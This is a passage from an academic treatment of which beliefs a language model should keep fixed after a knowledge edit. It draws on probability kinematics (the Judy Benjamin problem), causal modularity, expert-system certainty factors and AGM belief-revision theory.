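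### Conditioning in a larger space

Grove and Halpern think that Judy can do without a measure of change. They treat the message as a fact about what the officer believes, and she can condition on a fact in the ordinary way if her possibilities include the various things he might believe. Three assumptions then fill in the story:

- The officer has some credence in each of the four areas, and before he speaks Judy considers all combinations of these credences equally likely.
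- He always reports his probability for "headquarters, given Red", perhaps rounded, and never anything else.
- Judy trusts him, so her credence in each area is the average of the credences he might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Under the first assumption, the officer's credence in Blue is statistically independent of how he divides Red between its two areas. Judy therefore learns nothing about his credence in Blue from how he divides Red, and her average for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure he reports. *Updating Probabilities*, a later paper (2014), notes that each of the two Blue areas also stays at 1/4.

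The starting assumption matters because, as Grove and Halpern admit, "equally likely" has no unique meaning for continuous quantities. If Judy spread her beliefs evenly over the squares of the officer's probabilities, she would start with different beliefs. Grove and Halpern defend their set-up as a plausible completion of the story and conclude that no mechanical rule can replace asking where information came from.

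McNamara reaches 1/2 by enlarging the set of possibilities in a different way. Each possibility is now an ordered list of worlds, as if drawn one at a time from an urn, and the first world in the list is the actual one. The conditional "if Red, then headquarters" is true of a list if the first Red world in it is a headquarters world. Whether the list begins with a Red world doesn't affect which Red world comes first, so Judy can raise her credence in the conditional to 3/4 by Jeffrey revision without changing her credence in Red.

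### The case for letting the condition move

Suppose the officer had said that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the headquarters area. That rules out one of the four areas and seems to do nothing else. Ruling it out by conditioning raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 0.50/0.75, or 2/3. Van Fraassen credits this point to Peter Williams, and it made him more sympathetic to minimizing relative entropy, which gives Blue a probability that approaches 2/3 smoothly as the reported probability of headquarters given Red approaches 1. Someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for every reported probability below 1 must either accept a sudden jump at 1 or deny that ordinary conditioning is the right response to certainty.

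Both replies have defenders. Eva and colleagues recommend minimizing inverse relative entropy when the reported probability is below 1 and conditioning when it is exactly 1, so they accept the jump as real. Grove and Halpern take a report of "1" to mean "extremely close to 1", which leaves the Red second company area with a tiny probability and Blue at 1/2.

Relative entropy also gives the right answer in some situations. Suppose an exercise drops 1,000 patrols independently, each equally likely to land in any of the four areas. Afterwards someone announces that exactly three quarters of the patrols in Red landed in its headquarters area. Lopsided splits are more common in small groups than in large ones, so the announcement is evidence that fewer patrols than usual landed in Red. The most likely number in Blue is about 533. Independence fails here because the announcement concerns an observed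 frequency, whose probability depends on how many patrols landed in Red.

Other writers defend the entropy answer in Judy's case. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive treatment of the case supports it and that its opponents assume independence where they shouldn't. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) also tries to explain the rise in Blue's probability. According to Eva and colleagues, its justification assumes that the informant has left out nothing relevant. That assumption is strong here because the officer's radio died mid-message.

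McCutcheon (2018), in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, argues against both camps. If Judy regards the officer as better informed than she is, her credence in Blue should equal the average of the credences she thinks he might have. Her possible credences after hearing his message must therefore average out to her current one, so if some messages would raise her credence in Blue, others must lower it. Minimizing relative entropy violates this when the officer reports only how he divides Red, because every uneven division raises her credence in Blue and none lowers it. Judy could work this out before he spoke, so she would have to raise her credence in advance.

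The objection to keeping Blue at 1/2 concerns reports of certainty. Suppose the officer has ruled out the Red second company area and nothing else. He could say, "If you are in Red territory, you are certainly in the headquarters area," or, with a different habit of reporting, "If you are not in the Red headquarters area, you are certainly in Blue territory." He would make either statement in exactly the same circumstances, so Judy should end up with the same beliefs. But if she keeps her credence that she is in Red territory, Blue stays at 1/2. If she instead keeps her credence that she is not in the Red headquarters area, that area stays at 1/4 and Blue rises to 3/4.

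McCutcheon thinks that in this extreme case, Judy's probability that she is in Blue should be between 1/2 and 2/3. Evidence can usually rule out a small region more easily than a large one, so when it rules out neither, the small region gains on the large one. Suppose you leave a poker game in which one player has 2% of the chips. If you return after a while and find that nobody has gone out, that player's chance of winning is more than 2%. Similarly, the Red headquarters area should gain a little on Blue when the officer has ruled out neither.

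McCutcheon also used a four-player betting game to simulate an officer whose credences drift at random as evidence comes in. With 75,000 hands per game, the average credence in Blue was 0.527 after a report of 3/4 and 0.664 after a report of certainty. With 250,000 hands, which represent a better-informed officer, the averages were 0.492 and 0.653. So the right answer depends on how much evidence Judy thinks the officer had, and he concludes that the problem has no canonical solution.

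This is a serious objection to holding P(B) fixed by default when the officer reports a certainty, but a weak one for the message Judy actually received. The two descriptions above are interchangeable only because the officer has excluded an area, and the simulated answers for 3/4 fall on both sides of 1/2, within 0.03 of it. McCutcheon undermines Grove and Halpern's derivation more directly. Their even spread of beliefs makes the officer over 390 times as likely to have a credence in Blue between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001. But an officer with good evidence that Judy is in Red would have a credence near zero.

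### When a report leaves the condition alone

Much of this disagreement is about what else Judy can infer from the fact that the officer said what he said. Let M be the event that a source makes a particular report. By Bayes's rule,

P(B|M)/P(not-B|M) = P(B)/P(not-B) × P(M|B)/P(M|not-B).

The credence in B stays the same if and only if the last fraction is 1. Independence therefore holds when the source would have been equally likely to make the report whether B was true or false, given everything the believer already knows.

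In Douven and Romeijn's sundowners example, learning a conditional should not change belief in its condition. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at the Westcliff hotel and expect to sit inside if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Suppose Sarah's credence in rain was 0.3, and her credence in having drinks if it rained was 0.8. If she merely ruled out "rain and drinks", her credence in rain would fall to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. But the booking is equally likely whether or not it rains, so her credence in rain should stay at 0.3. Eva and colleagues get this result from ordinary conditioning by adding to Sarah's beliefs the proposition that something will keep the sisters from sitting inside, and treating it as independent of rain.

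In another of Douven and Romeijn's examples, credence in the condition should fall. A jeweller has been robbed and shot, perhaps by two people. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. After hearing several witnesses, an inspector tells her, "If Henry robbed the jeweller, then he also shot him." Presumably the witnesses indicate that one person did both. Kate would find that much more surprising if Henry was the robber than if somebody else was, so the last fraction is below 1.

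Coherence also limits which of her old credences Kate can keep, because P(A) can never be lower than P(A|B) × P(B). Suppose her credence was 0.02 that Henry shot the jeweller (A) and 0.3 that he robbed him (B), and she now gives 0.95 to A given B. She must either raise A to at least 0.285 if she keeps B at 0.3, or lower B to 0.021 or less if she keeps A at 0.02. Adams revision always keeps B fixed, however firmly she disbelieved A.

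Douven and Romeijn propose to handle such conflicts with a weighted Hellinger distance, in which a larger weight on a world makes its probability harder to change. In their example, a believer has a credence of 0.80 in the condition and 0.20 in the consequent, then learns that the consequent has a probability of 0.75 if the condition holds. With equal weights, credence in the condition falls to 0.71 and credence in the consequent rises to 0.68. With a weight of 100 on the worlds where the consequent is true, credence in the condition falls to 0.13 and credence in the consequent stays at 0.20. The result depends largely on the weights, and Douven and Romeijn accept that choosing them may be a skill with no further rule to guide it.

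Learning a conditional can also raise belief in its condition. In an example that Eva and colleagues take from Douven and Dietz, Harry doubts that Sue passed a recent exam. He is puzzled to see her buying a ski outfit. Tom then tells him that if she passed, her father will take her skiing, and Harry now thinks it more likely that she passed. Eva and colleagues reply that the conditional alone isn't responsible for the rise, because Harry also has the evidence of the ski outfit.

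Invented numbers show how the two pieces of evidence combine. Suppose Harry's credence that Sue passed is 0.30, and his credence that she is going on a ski trip is 0.05 whether or not she passed. Suppose also that she buys an outfit with probability 0.9 if she is going on a trip and 0.05 if she isn't. Seeing the purchase leaves his credence that she passed at 0.30, because he doesn't yet connect passing with skiing. If he then applies Adams revision to raise the probability of a trip given a pass to 0.95, his credence that she passed stays at 0.30, which is wrong. If he instead applies that revision to the beliefs he had before he saw Sue, and then takes account of the purchase, his credence that she passed rises to 0.80.

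So the result can depend on whether Adams revision or ordinary conditioning is applied first. Tom's remark describes how Sue's father makes decisions, and Harry should first revise his beliefs about that and then reinterpret what he saw. A language model can be in Harry's position before an edit, because its training may have included evidence that bears on B only once P(A|B) has its new value. A locality test that requires P(B) to stay the same would then penalise the better response, which is to change P(B).

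### How people learn conditional probabilities

Strößner and Hahn (2023), in *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, tested whether people's judgements follow the modular pattern. In one of their stories, Pierre's friend Maria has gone on either a boat trip or a bike trip, and he considers the two equally likely. He also thinks she is equally likely to be back for dinner after either trip. He then reads how likely she is to be back if she went by bike. Participants judged whether he should revise his belief that she will be back, from −2 ("much less likely") to 2 ("much more likely"), and what his final belief should be, from −2 ("very unlikely") to 2 ("very likely").

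Each participant saw four such stories, all with the same combination of earlier view and news, mixed with four fillers. When the news repeats the earlier view, Pierre should change nothing. When it contradicts the earlier view, modularity implies that his final belief should be the average of the two. For example, if the probability is 0.9 for one trip and 0.1 for the other, he should end up at 0.5.

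In the first experiment, the stories stated that the protagonist still thought the other trip just as likely and had learned nothing about it. The second experiment left those statements out. Strößner and Hahn excluded anyone who failed more than two of eight reading checks or reported knowing about Bayesianism, which cut the first sample from 117 people to 57 and the second from 101 to 67. The average ratings were:

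| Earlier view, then news | Revision, fixity stated | Revision, not stated | Final belief, fixity stated | Final belief, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, then likely | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Unlikely, then unlikely | 0.07 | −0.35 | −0.68 | −0.95 |
| Unlikely, then likely | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Likely, then unlikely | −0.39 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.23 |

The final beliefs are fairly close to the modular answers, especially in the first experiment. The revision ratings are less orderly. Without the statements about fixity, participants wanted to revise even when the news repeated what the protagonist already thought. News that something was likely also affected their ratings more than news that it was unlikely. Including the excluded participants shrinks the downward revision in the last row of the first experiment from −0.39 to −0.02.

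When the statements disappeared, the final beliefs moved slightly towards the news in all four groups. Strößner and Hahn point out that if participants had reacted to contradictory news by deciding that the condition was probably false and Maria hadn't gone by bike, their final beliefs would have stayed nearer to the earlier view. Strößner and Hahn suggest that the news stood out more once the statements were gone.

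This is only indirect support for Independence, because neither experiment measured how likely participants now thought the bike trip was. The stories were also closer to the sundowners case than to Kate's, since a tourist guide's information about bike routes has no bearing on which trip Maria chose. *Learning from conditional probabilities* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, compares problems that probability theory settles by itself with problems like Judy's, where it doesn't determine the answer.

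## How causal direction and the reason for a change decide what stays fixed

Independence treats P(B) and P(A|B) as separate pieces of a set of beliefs, so that one can change while the other stays put. But the same beliefs also come apart in another way. The probability that Arthur Green studied at the architecture school (B) and is an architect (A) equals both of these products:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

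Each product is a *factorisation*, and its terms are *factors*. Arthur's whole table can be calculated from P(B) = 0.5, P(A|B) = 0.8 and P(A|not-B) = 0.1, or from P(A) = 0.45, P(B|A) = 0.889 and P(B|not-A) = 0.182. The probabilities alone give no reason to prefer one set of three over the other.

The choice affects which probabilities stay fixed after an edit. Suppose again that an edit lowers P(A|B) from 0.8 to 0.4. An editor who starts from the school keeps P(B) and P(A|not-B). An editor who starts from the occupation keeps P(B|A) and P(B|not-A), and so must lower P(A) to 0.12 to reach 0.4.

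| Probability that Arthur | Before | Starting from the school | Starting from the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| is an architect, given that he studied there | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| is an architect, given that he did not | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| studied there | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| is an architect | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| studied there, given that he is an architect | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both results are coherent, and both editors held "the other factor" fixed. The school-first column fits the news that the school's courses rarely lead to a career in architecture. The occupation-first column fits the news that architects are much rarer than previously thought, though most of them still come from the school. Probabilistic modularity gives the school-first answer, but there is reason to accept that answer only if one already regards P(B) and P(A|B) as the right factors. The choices multiply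 as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each order gives a factorisation.

### Factors as mechanisms

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that records one choice of factors. Each variable is a point, arrows run between the points without forming a loop, and the variables with arrows into a given variable are its *parents*. The joint probability is the product, over all variables, of the probability of each one given its parents. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, use the example of a pavement that may be wet from rain or from a sprinkler, both of which depend on the season:

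P(season) × P(rain|season) × P(sprinkler|season) × P(wet|rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery|wet).

If every variable has two values, this network needs 11 numbers, whereas an unrestricted table needs 31. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing. For example, no arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, because once we know whether the pavement is wet, the season makes no difference to how slippery it is.

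Independences like this one can rule out some diagrams, but they often don't determine the direction of an arrow. With only two variables, fire and smoke, an arrow in either direction can represent any joint distribution. People prefer the arrow from fire to smoke because they know how changing one affects the other. Lighting a fire produces smoke, but running a smoke machine doesn't start a fire.

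On the causal reading of a network, each factor describes a separate process that sets one variable in response to its parents. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's own process and leaves the others running, so one can calculate its effects by deleting a single factor. Turning the sprinkler on by hand deletes P(sprinkler|season):

P(season) × P(rain|season) × P(wet|rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery|wet).

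Turning the sprinkler on makes the pavement more likely to be wet but doesn't change the probabilities of the seasons. Merely seeing the sprinkler on would have been evidence about the season.

The formal condition behind this calculation is also called modularity. For a variable V with parents PA, and any set S of variables that includes neither V nor its parents,

P(v|pa, do(s)) = P(v|pa).

Under this condition, intervening on other variables doesn't change how a variable responds to its own causes. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this condition, together with the requirement that the diagram's independences still hold after every intervention, is equivalent to the rule of deleting factors. A modeller can therefore check a causal network one variable at a time.

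Arthur's schooling comes before his occupation and influences it, so the causal factors are P(B) and P(A|B). A change in how the school prepares its students doesn't affect attendance, at least until applicants hear about it, which is a good reason for Independence. Causal modularity gives less support to the other half of the standard, which keeps P(A|not-B) fixed. The process that leads people into architecture includes both people who attended the school and people who didn't. If the building industry collapsed, P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) would both fall. But P(A|not-B) should stay fixed when the news is specifically about the school.

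If B is an effect of A, the case for Independence is much weaker. Heckerman reports in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that physicians would rather estimate the probability of a symptom given a disease than the reverse. He cites Max Henrion's explanation that the probability of the symptom given the disease is a stable property of the disease, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common the disease is and how common other diseases that could explain the symptom are. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, and 10% of people are ill. Then 18% test positive, and half of those are ill. If instead only 1% of people are ill, the probability of illness given a positive test falls from 50% to 8.3%, and the proportion who test positive falls to 10.8%. Someone who learned only the new conditional probability and applied Adams revision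 would still believe that 18% test positive.

### Discovering a fact and making it true

Causal direction also explains why the earlier request to raise the model's belief that Arthur is an architect had two readings. If someone discovers that he is an architect, P(B), the probability that he went to the school, rises from 0.5 to 0.889. But if a new law makes everyone in his town an architect, his occupation no longer depends on his schooling, so P(B) stays at 0.5.

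| | Before | Discovered | Made true by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied there, is an architect | 0.40 | 0.889 | 0.50 |
| Studied there, is not an architect | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not study there, is an architect | 0.05 | 0.111 | 0.50 |
| Did not study there, is not an architect | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The two cases differ only in upstream facts and whatever else depends on them. Suppose 90% of architects and 10% of other people carry professional insurance, regardless of where they studied. The probability that Arthur is insured then rises from 0.46 to 0.9 in both cases.

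Schooling is upstream of occupation, but editing Arthur's schooling avoids the problem only if the two facts have no common cause. In that case, P(A) becomes 0.8 whether he turns out to have attended or someone enrols him. Suppose instead that half of the people like Arthur come from families of builders, and that 80% of these attend the school, compared with 20% of the rest. Among those who attend, 90% of those from builders' families and 40% of the others become architects. Among those who don't attend, 30% and 5% do. These numbers produce exactly Arthur's original table.

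Discovering that Arthur attended still gives P(A) = 0.8, partly because attendance is evidence that he comes from a family of builders. If a lottery enrols him, his attendance is no evidence about his family, so P(A) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The original diagram left out family, which affects both variables, so P(A|B) mixed the effect of the school with the effect of the family. Keeping P(A|B) at 0.8 is therefore right when the edit corrects a belief, but not when it represents a change made from outside, such as the lottery.

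### Revision and update

In database research, *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) makes a similar distinction between two reasons to change a store of facts. *Revision* incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. *Update* keeps the store current as the world changes, for instance when Joe's salary goes up by 5% or a robot acts.

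In their best-known example, someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. If she looks in and sees the book on the floor, she can conclude that the magazine is somewhere else. But if she sends in a robot to put the book on the floor, she can't conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there. Aravanis (2021) credits this example with exposing a limit of AGM theory, the classical account of all-or-nothing belief change. The theory fits the first case but not the second.

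Updating means working out, for each possibility separately, what the change would have done to it. For Arthur, the 0.10 probability of "studied there, is not an architect" moves to "studied there, is an architect". Likewise, the 0.45 for "did not study there, is not an architect" moves to "did not study there, is an architect". P(B) stays at 0.5, the same result as for the law.

However, we also need to know why the world changed. "Arthur qualified as an architect last week" reports a change that presumably came about in the usual way, so the report is good evidence that he trained at the school. P(B) should stay at 0.5 only if something other than the usual causes made him an architect.

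"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a standard kind of test edit, fits either reading. It could correct a mistake about where the tower has always been, or it could report that someone has moved it. The two readings preserve different beliefs:

| Existing belief | The tower was always in Rome | Someone moved the tower to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | Keep | Keep |
| Workers put it up in Paris | Give up | Keep |
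| Visitors to the 1889 World's Fair in Paris walked under it | Give up, or relocate the fair | Keep |
| Old photographs show it beside the Seine | Find another explanation | Keep |
| Towers of that size stay where their builders put them | Keep | Give up |
| It is in France now | Give up | Give up |

Most tests check beliefs like the one in the last row, for which every reading gives the same answer. Anyone writing a test about where the tower was built would first have to choose a reading. Real edit requests include both updates and revisions. Replacing Theresa May with Boris Johnson is an update and should not change beliefs about May's years in office, while correcting a wrong birthplace is a revision and should also affect beliefs about the person's childhood. Yet the editing method receives both in the same form, (s, r, o → o\*).

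### Whether every mechanism can change alone

The causal case for modularity assumes that one process can change while the others continue as before. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, makes this part of the definition of a mechanism. It must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves independently of the rest. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the condition that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. Using modularity as a premise, they argue that this condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate effects, so nobody can reject the condition and keep that view.

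Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general. In *Modularity* (2001) she describes a toaster in which a moving lever pushes out the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so as long as the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. She also argues that if modularity held everywhere, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse. Engineers may not be able to build one today, but it would be strange if the concept of causation ruled it out.

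Hausman answers that effects with the same main cause still differ in their background conditions. For example, the rack moves partly because of the bolt, which has nothing to do with the circuit. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of the toaster's design. It explains why the lever moves the rack at all, and she doesn't count it as a further cause inside the toaster. Background conditions that differ are often disturbances, which tend to break the connection between cause and effect, while the argument requires a way to adjust the effect smoothly.

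She also denies that people need modularity to learn about causes or to use them. For example, giving patients a medicine makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers give the control group a similar-looking treatment so that this extra effect cancels out, rather than looking for a way to deliver the drug without it.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and reconstructed it. They also disputed her claim that their condition typically fails when a cause produces by-products by chance. Suppose a process makes a chemical with probability 0.8, and a pollutant appears exactly when the chemical does. Given the process, the two occur together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.64. A fuller description might remove the discrepancy, for instance if a valve's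 position determined both outcomes. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition also contradict the common expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously.

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, answered that their proof is invalid, and that its premise is that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, also found the argument invalid. He showed that reformulating modularity would repair it, but doubted that the repaired argument adds much insight.

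Hausman and Woodward argue persuasively that modularity is worth having because, where it holds, people can predict the result of changing one thing. They haven't shown that causation guarantees it, and the toaster example is good evidence that it doesn't. But Cartwright's 2001 argument targets the claim that every effect has a cause it shares with no other effect. The condition for causal networks can rest on a weaker idea, that one could replace a single process without changing the others. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that this is always possible either, but she sets the question aside.

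Both kinds of case come up in model editing. Where Arthur studied and what he does for a living can vary separately. But "Ann is married to Ben" and "Ben is married to Ann" must change together, like the rack and the lever, so any sensible standard would require an edit to one to change the other.

### Uncertain rules in expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to maintain uncertain knowledge one piece at a time. MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections, stored medical knowledge as rules of the form "if E, then H". Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence E should raise or lower belief in the hypothesis H. Many people praised such systems because programmers could add or delete a rule without rewriting the others.

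Heckerman and Horvitz (1988), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, point out that this praise conflates two properties. A rule base is *syntactically* modular if it still works as a program after someone changes a rule. It is *semantically* modular if the remaining rules are also still correct. Logical rules have both properties. For example, the rule that parallel lines don't intersect stays correct whatever else one learns. Uncertain rules are usually only syntactically modular.

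Their urn example shows why. Someone has one of two urns and thinks it is equally likely to be either. Urn 1 contains one white ball and two black, and urn 2 contains two white and one black. He draws balls without putting them back, and wants a rule for how much drawing a black ball should raise his belief that he has urn 1.

- If the first ball is black, his credence in urn 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second is also black, it rises to 1, because urn 2 had only one black ball.
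- If the first ball is white, his credence in urn 1 falls to 1/3. If the second is black, it rises only to 1/2.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, P(E|H)/P(E|not-H). For a black ball on the second draw, this ratio is infinite if the first ball was black and 2 if it was white. The second ball is therefore conclusive in the first case and modest evidence in the second, so no single certainty factor can be right for both.

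Heckerman and Horvitz state that when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis H, the rules are semantically modular if and only if the pieces are independent both given H and given not-H. Draws meet this condition if each ball is put back before the next draw, and a black ball then always has a likelihood ratio of 2.

Adding a third urn breaks it again. Suppose urn 1 is half white and half black, urn 2 is all white and urn 3 is all black. Each urn is equally likely, and every ball goes back after its draw. A black ball on the first draw leaves the probability of urn 1 at 1/3, because half the balls in the other two urns are also black. But if the first ball is white, it rules out urn 3, and a black ball on the second draw then proves that the urn is urn 1. The draws are independent given any particular urn, but "not urn 1" covers two urns, and the first draw changes their relative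 probabilities. Most diagnoses involve more than two candidate diseases, so the condition almost never holds in medicine. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, found the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1, a system that scored diseases partly by adding up ratings of how strongly each symptom suggested them.

Rules also interfere with each other when one effect has several possible causes. Suppose Mr. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm is ringing, and the alarm is sensitive to earthquakes. With Heckerman's probabilities for this story, the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.94%. If Holmes then learns that there has been an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls to 0.05%. The strength of the rule "if alarm, then burglary" therefore depends heavily on what he knows about earthquakes, even though burglaries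 and earthquakes are unrelated.

Heckerman and Horvitz recommend a network in place of the rules, because it has a weaker form of modularity that still holds under uncertainty. Suppose Holmes's neighbour has phoned to tell him about the alarm, and Holmes then remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that the neighbour owes him a prank. He adds a variable for the date, with an arrow to the phone call, and has to reassess only the probability of the call given its causes. The probability of the alarm given a burglary or an earthquake stays the same. The probability of a burglary given the phone call changes, although Holmes has learned nothing new about burglars.

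## What belief revision theory keeps when beliefs are all or nothing

An edit request gives one answer to drop and another to adopt, without probabilities, as if a model either believed a fact or didn't. AGM theory deals with rational change in such all-or-nothing beliefs. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), their model and its offshoots still form the core of the field. Hase and colleagues also treat model editing as belief revision, but they use a Bayesian reasoner as their standard.

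### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM theory describes a believer by her *belief set*, K, which contains every sentence she accepts and everything that follows logically from those sentences. This means K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of X's logical consequences. Nobody draws every consequence of her beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what a believer is committed to believing.

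There are three operations on a belief set:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and puts nothing in its place.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes other beliefs where this is necessary to keep the result consistent.

Replacing a model's answer is a revision. Making it forget an answer without supplying a new one is closer to a contraction. The standard construction builds revision out of the other two operations, by first withdrawing the belief that p is false and then adding p:

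K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

### What the postulates keep

AGM theory doesn't single out one correct procedure. It lists postulates that any rational procedure should satisfy, and four of the basic ones for revision determine what stays and what goes:

- Success: p ∈ K ∗ p. The believer accepts the new sentence.
- Consistency: K ∗ p is consistent if p is.
- Inclusion: K ∗ p ⊆ K + p. She ends up with no beliefs beyond those that follow from p and her old beliefs together.
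- Vacuity: if not-p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p. If p doesn't contradict her old beliefs, she keeps all of them.

*Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes that Vacuity also goes by the name Preservation.

Success and Consistency are the only postulates that require removing beliefs. If K contains not-p, revising by p must remove not-p and at least one member of every group of beliefs that together imply it. Success is the most controversial postulate, because a person may reasonably refuse to believe something far-fetched. That objection matters less for a model edit, because the editor has already decided what the model should accept.

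The contraction postulate that protects the most beliefs, and the most disputed, is Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If a believer withdraws p and later adds it back, she regains everything she lost. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would bring back her beliefs in both the son and the daughter.

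Recovery also has no effect on the result of revision. Suppose someone withdraws p to accept not-p. For each old belief q, Recovery guarantees only that she keeps "if p then q". This conditional follows from not-p anyway, because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false.

### Choosing which belief to give up

Suppose a believer accepts three sentences about Arthur Green:

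- B: he studied at the architecture school.
- B → A: if he studied there, he is an architect.
- A: he is an architect.

She then learns that he is not an architect. Dropping A alone is not enough, because the other two sentences imply it. She can conclude that he didn't study there, conclude that studying there didn't make him an architect, or give up both beliefs and stay undecided. All three responses satisfy the postulates.

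Gärdenfors proposed settling such cases with an *entrenchment* ordering, which ranks sentences by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry. The believer gives up the least entrenched sentences first. When she contracts by p, she keeps an old belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. The ordering has to obey rules, such as that a sentence can't be more entrenched than its consequences and that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

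Here are two permissible orderings for Arthur's case, with higher numbers for more entrenched sentences:

| Sentence | Conditional firmer | Schooling firmer |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 |
| B → A | 3 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| A or B | 2 | 3 |

In the first ordering, "A or B" is no more entrenched than A, so the believer gives up B. The believer keeps the conditional, because "A or (B → A)" is equivalent to B → A, which ranks above A. After adding not-A, the believer concludes that Arthur didn't study at the school. In the second ordering, the believer keeps B and gives up the conditional. If all four sentences ranked equally, the believer would give up both.

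Gärdenfors wanted laws of nature to outrank single facts, which suggests keeping the conditional if it rests on a general rule about the school. But neither the edit request nor the postulates specify an ordering, so the editor has to supply one or accept whatever ordering the model's training has produced.

A belief set also doesn't record where a belief came from. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) points out that AGM theory treats derived beliefs and independently held ones alike. One can instead revise a *belief base*, which lists only the beliefs someone holds independently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers her vote from the party's support, because he believes that she will vote for the subsidy if and only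 if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

Two models that give the same answers before an edit could differ in the same way. One might have learned from its training text that the Colosseum is in Italy, while another might infer it from Rome's location.

### Why unrelated beliefs can disappear

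Suppose the belief set about Arthur also contains "Paris is in France". When the believer learns that Arthur is not an architect, she could forget everything except the new sentence and its logical consequences. This revision would satisfy all the AGM postulates, even though she would no longer have a view about Paris.

The two postulates meant to limit change don't constrain the result when the new sentence contradicts an old belief. Vacuity doesn't apply. Inclusion applies, but it only requires the result to be contained in K + p, which is now contradictory. A contradiction implies every sentence, so any result satisfies Inclusion.

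*Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) uses Hans Rott's term for this response, "amnesic" revision. Rott concluded that it is "a pure myth" that AGM theory rests on a principle of minimal change, although textbooks and surveys often present it that way. This gap is serious for model editing because most edit requests contradict an answer the model already gives. An editing procedure could erase the rest of the model's knowledge and still count as rational by AGM standards.

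### Parikh's relevance postulate

To close the gap, Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed an extra axiom. A belief set *splits* if two sentences X and Y, which share no vocabulary, generate all of it: K = Cn(X, Y). If the new sentence p uses only the vocabulary of X, the axiom requires

K ∗ p = (Cn(X) ∗′ p) + Y,

where ∗′ is a revision carried out within the vocabulary of X. The believer revises the part that the news is about and carries the other part over unchanged.

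In Parikh's example, someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful. When he meets Susan and finds that she isn't beautiful, he should still believe that Barbara is rich. The axiom rules out amnesic revision because it would drop that belief. Parikh proved that the axiom is compatible with the six basic AGM postulates, and that every belief set in a finite language has a single finest splitting. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) extended the splitting result to infinite languages.

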